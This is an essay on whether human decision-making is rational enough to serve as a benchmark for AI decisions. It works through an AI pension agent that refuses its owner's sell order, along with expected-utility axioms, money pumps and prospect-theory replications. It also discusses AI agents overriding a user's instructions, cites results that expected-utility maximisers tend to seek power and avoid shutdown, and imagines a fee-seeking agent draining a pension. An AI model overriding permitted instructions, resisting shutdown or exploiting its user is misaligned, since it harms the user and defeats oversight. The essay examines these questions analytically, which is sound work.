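# Is human decision-making rational enough to be the benchmark for judging AI decisions?

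## What does it mean to judge an AI's decision by human ones?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make some decisions that people used to make for themselves, and a common way to judge such a decision is to ask what a person would have done. This method assumes that the person would have decided well. But people often depart from rational choice theory, which describes an agent who has consistent preferences and beliefs and uses those beliefs to pick the option that best satisfies the preferences. So when an AI system and a person disagree, either may be wrong.

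Suppose a saver holds her pension in shares and sells them after every market fall. She hands the pension over to an AI agent, a system that can trade for her as well as advise her. The market falls again, she tells the agent to sell, and it refuses. Has the agent acted against her interests, or protected them from her mistake?

The case is only slightly ahead of current practice. In *The Mills Review*, a report to the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority, Mills (2026) notes that two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own agents to trade on set criteria. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults commissioned for the review, 20% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that acted on its own within goals they had set. Mills describes a range of roles that a person can keep, from the operator, who uses AI as a tool, through the approver,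 who signs off key steps, to the observer, who sets limits in advance and then monitors the results. The saver's disagreement with her agent belongs near the observer's end of this range, because she wants a trade that the agent will not make, and an approver's power to block trades would not help her.

Real investors also sell in falling markets as the saver does, though usually less regularly. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021) studied the brokerage accounts of 298,556 American households between 2003 and 2015. They counted a panic sale when a household's shareholdings shrank by at least 90% within a month and its own trades accounted for at least half of the decline. By that strict measure, 9% of households panic-sold at least once, and about four in five of those did it only once. Selling cost investors money when the market was improving and protected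 them when it was deteriorating rapidly. Some investors plan to sell in a fall by using a stop-loss rule, which cuts a holding once its value drops to a preset threshold. So the saver's decision to sell does not by itself show that she made a mistake.

### Describing a decision and judging it

Economists describe her choice in terms of preferences, utility and beliefs. A preference is a ranking, such as preferring a small, safe pension to a larger one that might collapse. Utility is a number attached to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. A belief is her estimate of how likely something is, such as prices continuing to fall. Rational choice theory combines them by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option to get its expected utility, and picking the option with the highest total. The theory's axioms set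 out the conditions her preferences and beliefs must meet for this calculation to be possible. The same sale can have different causes. She may dislike losses intensely and judge the market correctly, or she may have an ordinary taste for risk and a badly mistaken belief about where prices are heading.

Three more terms describe how decisions go wrong, or seem to. Bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, which an observer who knows about it can predict. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case. Suppose ten advisers read the saver's file and estimate the risk of a further fall. They share a bias if they all overstate it, and they are noisy if their estimates range from 5% to 80%. Both can be true at once. A heuristic, such as "sell when the market drops by a tenth", is a simple rule for deciding that ignores some of the available information. Using one is not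 in itself an error, because the rule may serve the saver well or badly depending on the market conditions she faces.

All of this vocabulary can serve two different purposes. Someone may use it to describe how people do decide, or to lay down how they ought to. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the concept across AI, economics, philosophy and psychology, point out that expected utility theory has both readings. Read as a description, it makes predictions, and people's actual behaviour can refute them. As a norm it survives any amount of bad behaviour, in the way that the rules of arithmetic survive wrong sums. (Whether it is the right norm is a separate dispute.)

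They find a similar ambiguity in AI research, where a "rational" decision can mean the one closest to what a human would make, the one with the best outcome, or a good one reached as quickly as possible. If the saver's agent is judged by how closely it resembles the saver, its refusal to sell is a failure, but if it is judged by the outcome, the refusal might be exactly right.

### Three roles for a human benchmark

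A human benchmark is a set of human decisions used to assess AI decisions. It can serve as a standard of performance, as evidence of people's interests, or as the final authority on a decision. People easily switch between these uses, and human irrationality weakens each one in a different way.

Suppose the human decisions serve as a bar. The test is then whether pensions under the agent's management do better than pensions that savers manage themselves. Human error lowers this bar. An agent could lose half as much as a crowd of panicking savers, pass comfortably, and still manage pensions badly. The damage is limited, I̶n̶

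 though, because anyone can measure both sides against the same result, the size of the pension at retirement, and report how far each falls short. The trouble is greater where a tester uses the human decisions as the answer key, since the agent then loses marks every time it avoids a human error.

When human decisions serve as evidence, there is usually no separate result to check them against. An observer cannot see what the saver wants and has to infer it from what she does, so her errors affect the inference too. Noise does less harm than bias, because random errors tend to cancel out over many choices. If she mistakenly sells after every fall, her record looks just like that of someone who consistently wants to be out of a falling market, and a longer record makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

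If the standard is her authority, her decision settles the matter because the pension is hers, and proof that she chose badly does not by itself remove her right to choose. Inconsistency is a bigger problem. In a calm month she may order the agent to hold through any fall, and in a crash she may order it to sell. The agent cannot obey both orders, and because both are hers, her authority does not determine which one it should follow. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI meant to support human flourishing, leaves open the related questions of when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions.

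An argument that works for one role can therefore fail for another. Evidence that the agent earns more than the saver would have is relevant to whether it meets the bar, but doesn't establish whether it was entitled to refuse her.

### Which human?

"What a person would have decided" also doesn't specify which person. It could mean at least four: the average person, a competent professional, the person affected by the decision, or an idealised version of the person affected.

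Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare AI systems with something close to the average person across ten mental faculties. In their Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and a system's score is the percentage of that sample it outperforms. A system above the median on every faculty matches at least half of the sample, which tells us about its abilities but does not show that the median person decides well. Burnell and colleagues also set aside what they call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These include its willingness to take risks, which is what the saver and her agent disagree about.

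Other researchers compare AI systems with professionals, whose level of expertise varies between studies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed skilled workers in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research, sets a higher bar. At least two experts attempt each task after hours of paid preparation, and only the best attempt counts, so a system could beat the typical expert and still fall short. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, requires developers who cite an "expert" baseline to state the experts' fields and their education or experience. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell what the comparison means.

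For the saver, the obvious professional is a financial adviser, and the law already holds some advisers to a fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone with superior knowledge to act in the best interests of the person who relies on them. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes extending this duty to conversational AI systems, or at least to the companies that build them. A fiduciary may make honest mistakes but may not profit at the client's expense without her consent. Applying this standard shifts attention from whether the agent's forecast was better than the saver's to whether the agent acted loyally and in good faith.

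Erickson accepts that such an agent would sometimes go against a user's expressed wishes, and that a strict reading of the duty would threaten her autonomy. He answers that it could refuse egregious requests and otherwise advise and warn. He would separate the cases by how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on the user alone. He does not claim that these considerations yield a formula, and in the saver's case they might well support different responses.

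*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also favours standards tied to a role, such as that of a good assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the role. An adviser's existing duties would then be a starting point, but the standard agreed for a pension agent could differ from what human advisers do now.

The person affected has a stronger claim than any adviser to set the benchmark. The saver knows her debts, her health and how well she sleeps when the market is down. But the dispute is about her own habit, so using her actual decision as the benchmark assumes that she is right.

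That difficulty pushes many people towards the idealised saver, who knows the relevant facts and reasons without error. Nobody can observe her, so someone has to construct her from the real saver, and may build in their own opinions about pensions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an agent that infers a person's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto her behaviour. Part of the remedy it suggests is to ask the person. When a user expresses an interest in healthy living, the agent could ask which aspects of health she cares about before it optimises anything. A pension agent could likewise ask the saver what she wants to avoid when she sells.

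### What counts as her interests

A person's interests are what makes her life go better for her. Accounts differ on whether that is getting what she chooses, getting what she would want if informed, or something independent of her wants. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI system might follow, and the saver's agent could act differently depending on which one it followed.

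| What the agent follows | What it means for the saver |
|---|---|
| Instructions | She said "sell", so the agent sells, even if last month she told it never to. |
| Expressed intentions | If she meant "keep my retirement safe", selling may not be what she was asking for. |
| Revealed preferences (those inferred from behaviour) | She has sold after every fall, so the agent sells, even if she now asks it to hold. |
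| Informed preferences | The agent does what she would want if she knew the odds and reasoned soundly, which might be either. |
| Interest or well-being | The agent does what leaves her better off, even if she would not choose it when fully informed. |
| Values | The agent does what it morally ought to do, which may include respecting a choice that is bad for her. |

Gabriel moves down this list because each target has a defect that the next one is meant to fix. Instructions fail when they are taken too literally, as King Midas's wish was when everything he touched turned to gold. Following the person's intentions avoids this problem, but an intention can be misinformed or irrational, and a fast-acting system will face choices the person has formed no intention about.

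Revealed preferences fill such gaps with data on behaviour. Gabriel objects that they are reliable only for choices people actually face, and so give little guidance for rare emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a strong preference for the present. Some preferences are malicious or concern how other people should live. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little because she has learned to expect little. For example, a saver who grew up poor may settle for a smaller pension than she could safely have.

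Informed preferences remove errors of fact and reasoning, but the agent must now correct what it observes, and Gabriel notes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. Correction also does not guarantee a prudent result. In David Hume's view of reason, a person can be fully informed, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any end, including a self-destructive one. A perfectly informed saver might still sell because she minds a month of falling prices more than a poorer old age. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless ends, but they disagree about which ones are worthless.

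An objective account of well-being avoids that dispute by using goods such as health, security, social relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what reason requires. That seems plausible for which goods belong on the list, but less obvious for how much each should count. Security in old age may favour holding the shares, while autonomy counts against overruling her, so an agent that follows her well-being needs some way to weigh the two.

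Gabriel moves last to values because an action can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. Stealing, for example, might benefit the saver too. He favours principles that combine several of the targets, such as letting people direct a system within limits that protect others from harm. This again raises the question of who chooses the principles. Gabriel treats it as a problem of finding a fair procedure for people who disagree, because studying what people already choose or believe cannot settle what a system ought to do.

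## What does ideal rational choice require?

The idealised saver reasons without error. Researchers who call people biased often have expected utility theory in mind as their standard for error-free reasoning. A person can meet the theory's conditions while pursuing almost any goal, but the conditions are still demanding because they require her to be able to rank every pair of options she might ever face.

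### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version of the conditions for ideal rational choice in 1944, as axioms about lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to one or more outcomes with known probabilities. A fund with a 90% chance of a comfortable retirement and a 10% chance of a poor one is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed pension, which has a single outcome.

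Write X ≽ Y when a person likes X at least as much as Y. She strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. She is indifferent when both hold. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms in this form:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
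| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Her rankings carry over from one pair to the next. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse her preference. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z, for some p and q between 0 and 1 |

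Suppose the saver prefers fund X to fund Y, and learns that a coin toss will decide whether she gets the fund she picks or an ordinary savings account. Independence requires her to still pick X, since her choice of fund doesn't affect whether she gets the savings account. Continuity rules out a saver who would refuse every risk of ruin, however tiny, for the sake of a better pension.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. That is, there is a way to give each outcome x a number u(x) so that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

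EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The numbers come from her own preferences. A full pension is assigned a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0. If the axioms hold, some gamble between the two is exactly as good to her as a modest guaranteed pension. If that gamble is an 80% chance of the full pension and a 20% chance of ruin, the modest pension has a utility of 0.8. A fund with a 70% chance of the full pension and a 30% chance of ruin has an expected utility of 0.7, so she must prefer the modest pension.

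The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, a utility scale is like a temperature scale. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change the preferences they represent, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. It therefore makes no sense to say that one pension has twice the utility of another. Philosophers disagree about whether utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, or is only a convenient summary of preferences.

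The theorem shows that two descriptions of a person are equivalent. It does not prove that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, so that claim needs a separate argument.

### Beliefs

Market outcomes do not have known probabilities. Leonard Savage, a statistician, dealt with this in 1954 by replacing lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each way the world might be. His example was a cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelette. A fresh egg would make the omelette larger, but a rotten one would ruin it. Savage's axioms include counterparts of the four above. His version of independence, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same results whenever some event does not occur, a preference between them should depend only on their results when it does.

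Savage derived a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from preferences that satisfy his axioms. The probabilities represent the person's degrees of belief. If the saver would rather win a prize when the market rises than win the same prize when it doesn't, she must think a rise is more likely than not.

There is a separate argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the market will rise this month and a 60% chance that it won't. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rises, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 and collects one dollar whatever the market does. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a person's stated probabilities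 are safe from every Dutch book if and only if they fit some consistent assignment of probabilities.

Bayes' rule covers what to do when new evidence arrives. The new probability of a hypothesis H, given evidence E, is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the saver thinks there is a 20% chance that a long slump has begun. A sharp monthly fall happens half the time in a slump and a tenth of the time otherwise, so its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she sees a sharp fall, her probability of a slump should rise to 0.1 / 0.18, or about 56%. A Dutch book argument also supports this way of updating, because a bettor who knows that she updates by some other rule can arrange bets over time that guarantee her a loss.

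The saver orders her agent in a calm month to hold through any fall, then orders it to sell during one. Changing her mind after bad news is not irrational in itself. But a saver who follows Bayes' rule can work out in advance that a sharp fall would raise her estimate to 56%, and plan for it. If her utilities stay the same, the fall gives her no reason to abandon the plan. So if the real saver abandons it, her utilities have changed, she has updated wrongly, or her original plan left something out. The theory narrows down the explanations, but her agent can't use it to determine which is true.

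### The money pump

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms concerns preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000

She prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case she gives up only a little money for more prestige. But she prefers C to A, because choosing A would mean giving up $1,000, which is a lot of money.

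Suppose she holds contract A and the dean charges $1 per swap. She pays $1 to trade A for C, another to trade C for B, and another to trade B for A. She now has A again and is $3 poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can start again, and ten rounds cost her $30. (The dean in Gustafsson's story charges $20 a swap.) The argument assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.

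An obvious reply is that she could foresee this. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. If she held B, she would pay to swap it for A, so trading C for B would leave her with A and three dollars less than she started with. She prefers to keep C, so she makes only the first trade, from A to C. She has paid a dollar for a contract she likes better and has not been exploited.

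Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the offers. The dean now begins by asking for a dollar to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge. She reasons backwards again. She would accept the last offer and take C, so when he offers B she would really be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B. She prefers A even after paying the dollar, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. She loses the dollar because she reasons ahead, and Gustafsson describes a longer version that costs her over a million dollars.

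Another way out is to deny that the contract she ends up with is the one she started with. Perhaps she dislikes having paid for A when she could have kept it for free, and counts that as a different and worse outcome. Gustafsson replies that if any difference may count, no behaviour could violate the axioms, since a fine enough description would remove every inconsistency. He proposes treating outcomes as different only where a rational person could care about the difference. This seems necessary, but then nobody can apply the axioms without first judging which differences are reasonable to care about.

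Most people will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks the trap only needs to be possible, because whether someone is rational cannot depend on her luck in avoiding certain traders. He may well be right about rationality, but the mere possibility of a trap is a weaker reason to worry about a real person whose preferences sometimes form a cycle, because she may never lose money as a result.

### Preferences with gaps

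Completeness, the most disputed of the axioms, rules out preferential gaps, in which you neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. People often feel unable to rank two very different things, and Thornley tests whether this is indifference or a gap by slightly improving one of them. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still can't choose, you have a preferential gap.

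A trader can try to exploit them. You hold the egg, and he offers you the album in exchange. You have no preference against the swap, so you might accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. You have no preference against that either. If you accept both offers, you end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less.

But nothing in your preferences forces you to accept. Thornley proposes never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. You turned down the egg, so you don't take the egg minus a dollar. You keep the album, which you do not regard as worse. He argues that this policy protects you from every money pump aimed at completeness. He also shows that it never makes you act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know the offers in advance, and you can reason backwards from them.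 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a formal version of this reply by Petersen (2023), whose rule for sequences of choices makes people with gaps in their preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should guide a choice. When the trader offers the egg minus a dollar, the egg without the charge is no longer available, so he treats it as a sunk cost. He then constructs a longer series of offers that traps someone with incomplete preferences who takes precautions but considers only the options still ahead. The dispute is therefore about whether it is rational to let past refusals affect present choices. Thornley seems to have the stronger argument in this case, since his policy prevents a sure loss without making the person worse off by her own preferences, though anyone convinced that rational choice must ignore the past will disagree.

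Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so if rationality doesn't require completeness, those two requirements need other arguments. For continuity he offers only something close to a money pump, in which the agent behaves strangely but isn't guaranteed a loss. For example, a saver who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of ruin, and keep paying the same penny as the risk shrinks towards zero.

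Gaps in preferences also matter for people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedoms. She may have no settled view on how to weigh the risk of poverty against political freedom. An AI system with complete preferences would rank the two countries, and it might reliably steer her towards one before she had made up her mind. It would represent her less faithfully than a less consistent system that left the countries unranked.

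### Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Expected utility theory has other defences besides money pumps. Many defenders find each axiom plausible on its own. Others argue that expected utility maximisers do better in the long run, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument has lost favour. The encyclopedia also cites a proof by Hammond (1988) that anyone who departs from the theory will, over a series of choices, either be inconsistent or care about something besides the consequences. A critic can accept the proof and reply that it is reasonable to care about other things, such as the options one has already refused.

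The same article sets out four challenges to the theory: incommensurable goods, infinite value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Preferential gaps are an example of the first. The St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, illustrates the second. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8, and so on), and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If extra money matters less to a person the more she has, the game can have a finite expected utility, but the paradox returns when the prizes are amounts of utility rather than dollars.

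Imprecise probabilities are closer to the saver's problem. Suppose she can conclude from her evidence only that the chance of a slump is between 20% and 60%. Shares have a utility of 1 without a slump and 0 with one, and bonds have a utility of 0.5 either way. To maximise expected utility, she must choose a single probability. If she chooses 40%, shares have an expected utility of 0.6 and she buys them. A more cautious rule compares the options by their worst expected utility across the range. For shares that is 0.4, at a 60% chance of a slump, so she buys bonds. This caution about unknown odds is inconsistent with Savage's theory. Andrews thinks it may be reasonable, and notes that economists have worked out axioms for it too. If he is right, an agent could depart from expected utility because it was accounting for its own ignorance.

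The dispute has practical relevance to AI research, where some authors have argued, citing what they call coherence theorems, that sufficiently advanced systems will act as expected utility maximisers because any other system would be open to exploitation. Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited and found that none establishes this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if every alternative that does better in some circumstances does worse in others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

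Even a successful argument about rationality would not settle how AI systems will behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Bales's (2023) view that acting as an expected utility maximiser can have drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. A money pump needs a trader who knows the victim's preferences and can supply the goods. Ordinary fraudsters succeed with false information, and consistent preferences do not protect against that. Another objection is the amount of computation that maximising expected utility requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is not necessary for rational agency. That conclusion seems reasonable, given how much of the opposing case rests on completeness, though the argument against circular preferences survives most of these criticisms.

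### Consistency and good ends

Even if the defenders are right on every point, the theory covers only part of what people usually mean by a good decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls it a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether a person's values are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly call it a theory of instrumental rationality. It addresses how people should pursue what they prefer, but not what is worth preferring.

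The gap in the requirements on beliefs is easy to overlook. A saver could be certain that the market always crashes in years divisible by four, and as long as her other probabilities were consistent with that belief, nobody could make a Dutch book against her. Bayes' rule specifies how she should revise her opinions from any starting point, and with a bad enough one she may keep this belief for a long time.

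An agent can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still pursue harmful ends. Imagine a pension agent whose only aim is to collect trading fees. It ranks every possible portfolio by expected fees, without cycles, and updates its forecasts by Bayes' rule. It satisfies every axiom while it drains the pension. Its consistency increases the harm, because a muddled agent with the same aim would probably take less. Agents without hostile aims can also be dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that, for a wide range of goals, expected utility maximisers tend to seek power over their surroundings and to avoid being shut down.

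An agent can satisfy the axioms even if it opposes the saver's interests in every choice. Suppose one agent serves her interests perfectly and consistently. If we multiply all its utilities by −1, we get a second agent that ranks every option in reverse and works to leave her as badly off as possible. The second agent's preferences are still complete, transitive, independent and continuous, because it too maximises the expected value of a utility function, so no test of the axioms can distinguish the two.

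Andrews wants developers to use such tests on language models, but he acknowledges that a model that passes behaves as if it had definite beliefs and a definite utility function, both of which "could be terrible". He recommends the tests as a complement to other forms of evaluation. Passing might still be some evidence of competence, because a system that contradicts itself will have trouble pursuing any aim, good or bad.

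An AI system's conformity to the axioms is no evidence that it acts in the saver's interests. By Bayes' rule, an observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and the saver's ideal agent and its mirror image would both be certain to pass a test of conformity. To find out whose interests the system serves, someone has to examine its goals and compare them with what is good for her. Failing a test does not prove that an agent is acting against her either. If she has not decided how much income she would give up for security, an agent that represents her faithfully will have the same gap in its preferences and so fail the test of completeness.

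## How far do people depart from the ideal?

People also fail some of these tests. In the best-known demonstration, from *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 70 people to imagine they had just received 1,000 and had to choose between a certain 500 more and a coin flip for another 1,000 or nothing. They asked a separate group of 68 to imagine receiving 2,000 and choosing between a certain loss of 500 and a coin flip to lose 1,000 or nothing. The money was imaginary and in Israeli pounds, and the median household then took home about 3,000 a month.

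| | Safe option | Gamble | Chose safe | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 1,000 | Gain 500, end with 1,500 | End with 2,000 or 1,000 | 84% | 16% |
| Start with 2,000 | Lose 500, end with 1,500 | End with 2,000 or 1,000 | 31% | 69% |

Anyone who cares only about how much money she ends up with faces the same choice in both rows. Yet 84% of the first group chose the safe option, compared with 31% of the second. If the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people (84 minus 31) would have switched from the safe option to the gamble had they answered both questions. That figure is an inference, because no participant in 1979 saw both. Some later accounts get this wrong. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), who put such questions to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, describe the same people as answering both.

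People who switch here violate a requirement more basic than the four axioms. The axioms apply to lotteries, which consist only of outcomes and probabilities, so the wording of an offer should make no difference. Researchers call this requirement description invariance and a violation of it a framing effect. Someone who switches prefers X to Y under one description and Y to X under the other, and no single ranking can contain both preferences. Her preferences could still be consistent if gaining 500 on top of 1,000 and losing 500 out of 2,000 were different outcomes for her. But then someone has to decide, as Gustafsson proposes, whether a rational person could care about the difference.

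### The Allais choices

Another classic demonstration changes the odds but keeps the style of the questions the same. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the original in 1953, with prizes of hundreds of millions of francs. Kahneman and Tversky used smaller sums and had the same 72 people make both choices.

| Choice | Option | What it pays | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
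| First | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Second | C | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| Second | D | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Most people (61%) chose both B and C. To see why expected utility theory forbids this, give the outcome "nothing" a utility of 0. Choosing B over A then means that

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). But choosing C over D means 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400), the opposite. No utility function fits both choices, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

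These choices violate the independence axiom. Options A and B both contain a 66% chance of winning 2,400. Replacing that with a 66% chance of winning nothing turns A into C and B into D. Since the change is the same for both options, it should not reverse anyone's preference. Kahneman and Tversky attribute the reversal to the extra weight people give to certainty. Eliminating a 1% chance of winning nothing feels like a large improvement, while a 34% chance of winning feels much like a 33% chance.

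### A theory of the departures

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's attempt to describe these choices with one set of rules. In the theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now, whereas expected utility theory is usually applied to what they end up with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. This means that each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

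They also estimated the function's shape. For their median participant, a gain of x had a value of about x^0.88, and a loss of the same size had a value of about −2.25 times that. These numbers reproduce the framing pair. A certain gain of 500 is worth 237, while half of the value of 1,000 is only 218, so the person takes the sure gain. With losses, the certain 500 is worth −534 and the coin flip −491, so she gambles. (This leaves out the theory's other component, which replaces probabilities with decision weights.)

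The weights matter most for rare events, which people tend to treat as more likely than they are. Given a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 5, 72% took the chance. Given a choice between a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 5, 83% took the certain loss. In each case, both options have the same average outcome. Taking the chance of a large gain resembles buying a lottery ticket, and paying 5 to avoid a large loss resembles buying insurance, so the same person can seem to seek risk when facing gains and avoid it when facing losses.

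The theory's prediction is less clear for the saver who sells after every market fall. If she measures from last month's peak, she already has a loss, which should make her more willing to gamble on a recovery by holding her shares. If she measures from today's value, a further fall would hurt more than twice as much as an equal rise would please, which should make her sell. The theory does not specify which reference point she will use, which is one of its weaknesses in predicting behaviour outside the laboratory.

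### Does the evidence replicate?

Many well-known findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments with larger samples. The original prospect theory experiments had only 64 to 141 people per question. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The researchers scaled the amounts of money to typical household income in each country, and every participant answered every question.

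With all countries pooled, 94% of the questions gave the same result as in 1979. So did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, which test the theory more directly because they include pairs like the two above. When each question was analyzed separately in each country, 81% of the results were statistically significant in the original direction. Chile had the lowest rate, at 69%. No demographic characteristic consistently predicted what people chose. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals.

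Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choices and expected utility theory for only 44%. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because answers chosen by coin toss would fit prospect theory about 75% of the time. Each comparison involves two questions with two options each, so there are four possible pairs of answers. Two pairs fit expected utility theory, and the researchers count these as fitting prospect theory as well. A third pair fits only prospect theory, and the fourth fits neither.

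In 47% of cases, people departed from expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and in 9% they departed in the opposite direction. Careless answers would split about evenly between the two directions, so a ratio of about five to one is good evidence that the departures are systematic and therefore count as bias in the sense defined earlier.

Few individuals show the whole pattern. The most common result was for a person to depart from expected utility theory in the predicted direction on five of the 13 comparisons. In an earlier replication, conducted in one country with participants who mostly had weak number skills, the most common result was two. So prospect theory describes a population better than it describes any one person in it, and an AI system that assumed every user had the typical biases would be wrong about many users.

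The reflection effect, the reversal of people's attitude to risk when gains become losses, had the weakest results. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, while the other five effects replicated in all 19 countries. For one pair of questions, the expected reversal appeared in only 16% of countries. In 1979, 65% of participants preferred a 20% chance of winning 4,000 to a 25% chance of winning 3,000. In the replication, people split almost evenly, both on this question and on the version with losses. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that these participants had no preference to reverse. That is plausible for this pair, but another reflection pair, with 0.1% chances, also failed in more than a third of countries.

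The replication has its own limits. The money was again hypothetical, although the researchers cite other work in which real stakes made little difference. The median participant was 29, and two-thirds had been to university. Repeating the 1979 questions also cannot show how often people face such choices in ordinary life.

### Errors of belief

People can also depart from the ideal by misjudging probabilities. In 1978 the physician Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if nothing else is known about her. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people.

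The most common answer, from 27 of the 60, was 95%. If the test detects every real case, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Researchers asked 60 people how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and 5% of healthy people test positive. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only about one positive result in 51, or 2%, is correct. Eleven of the 60 gave an answer near 2%. Those who said 95% had neglected the base rate, which is how common the disease is. More than thirty years later, another team put the same question to 61 people at a Boston hospital. Fourteen got it right, and 95% was still the most common answer.

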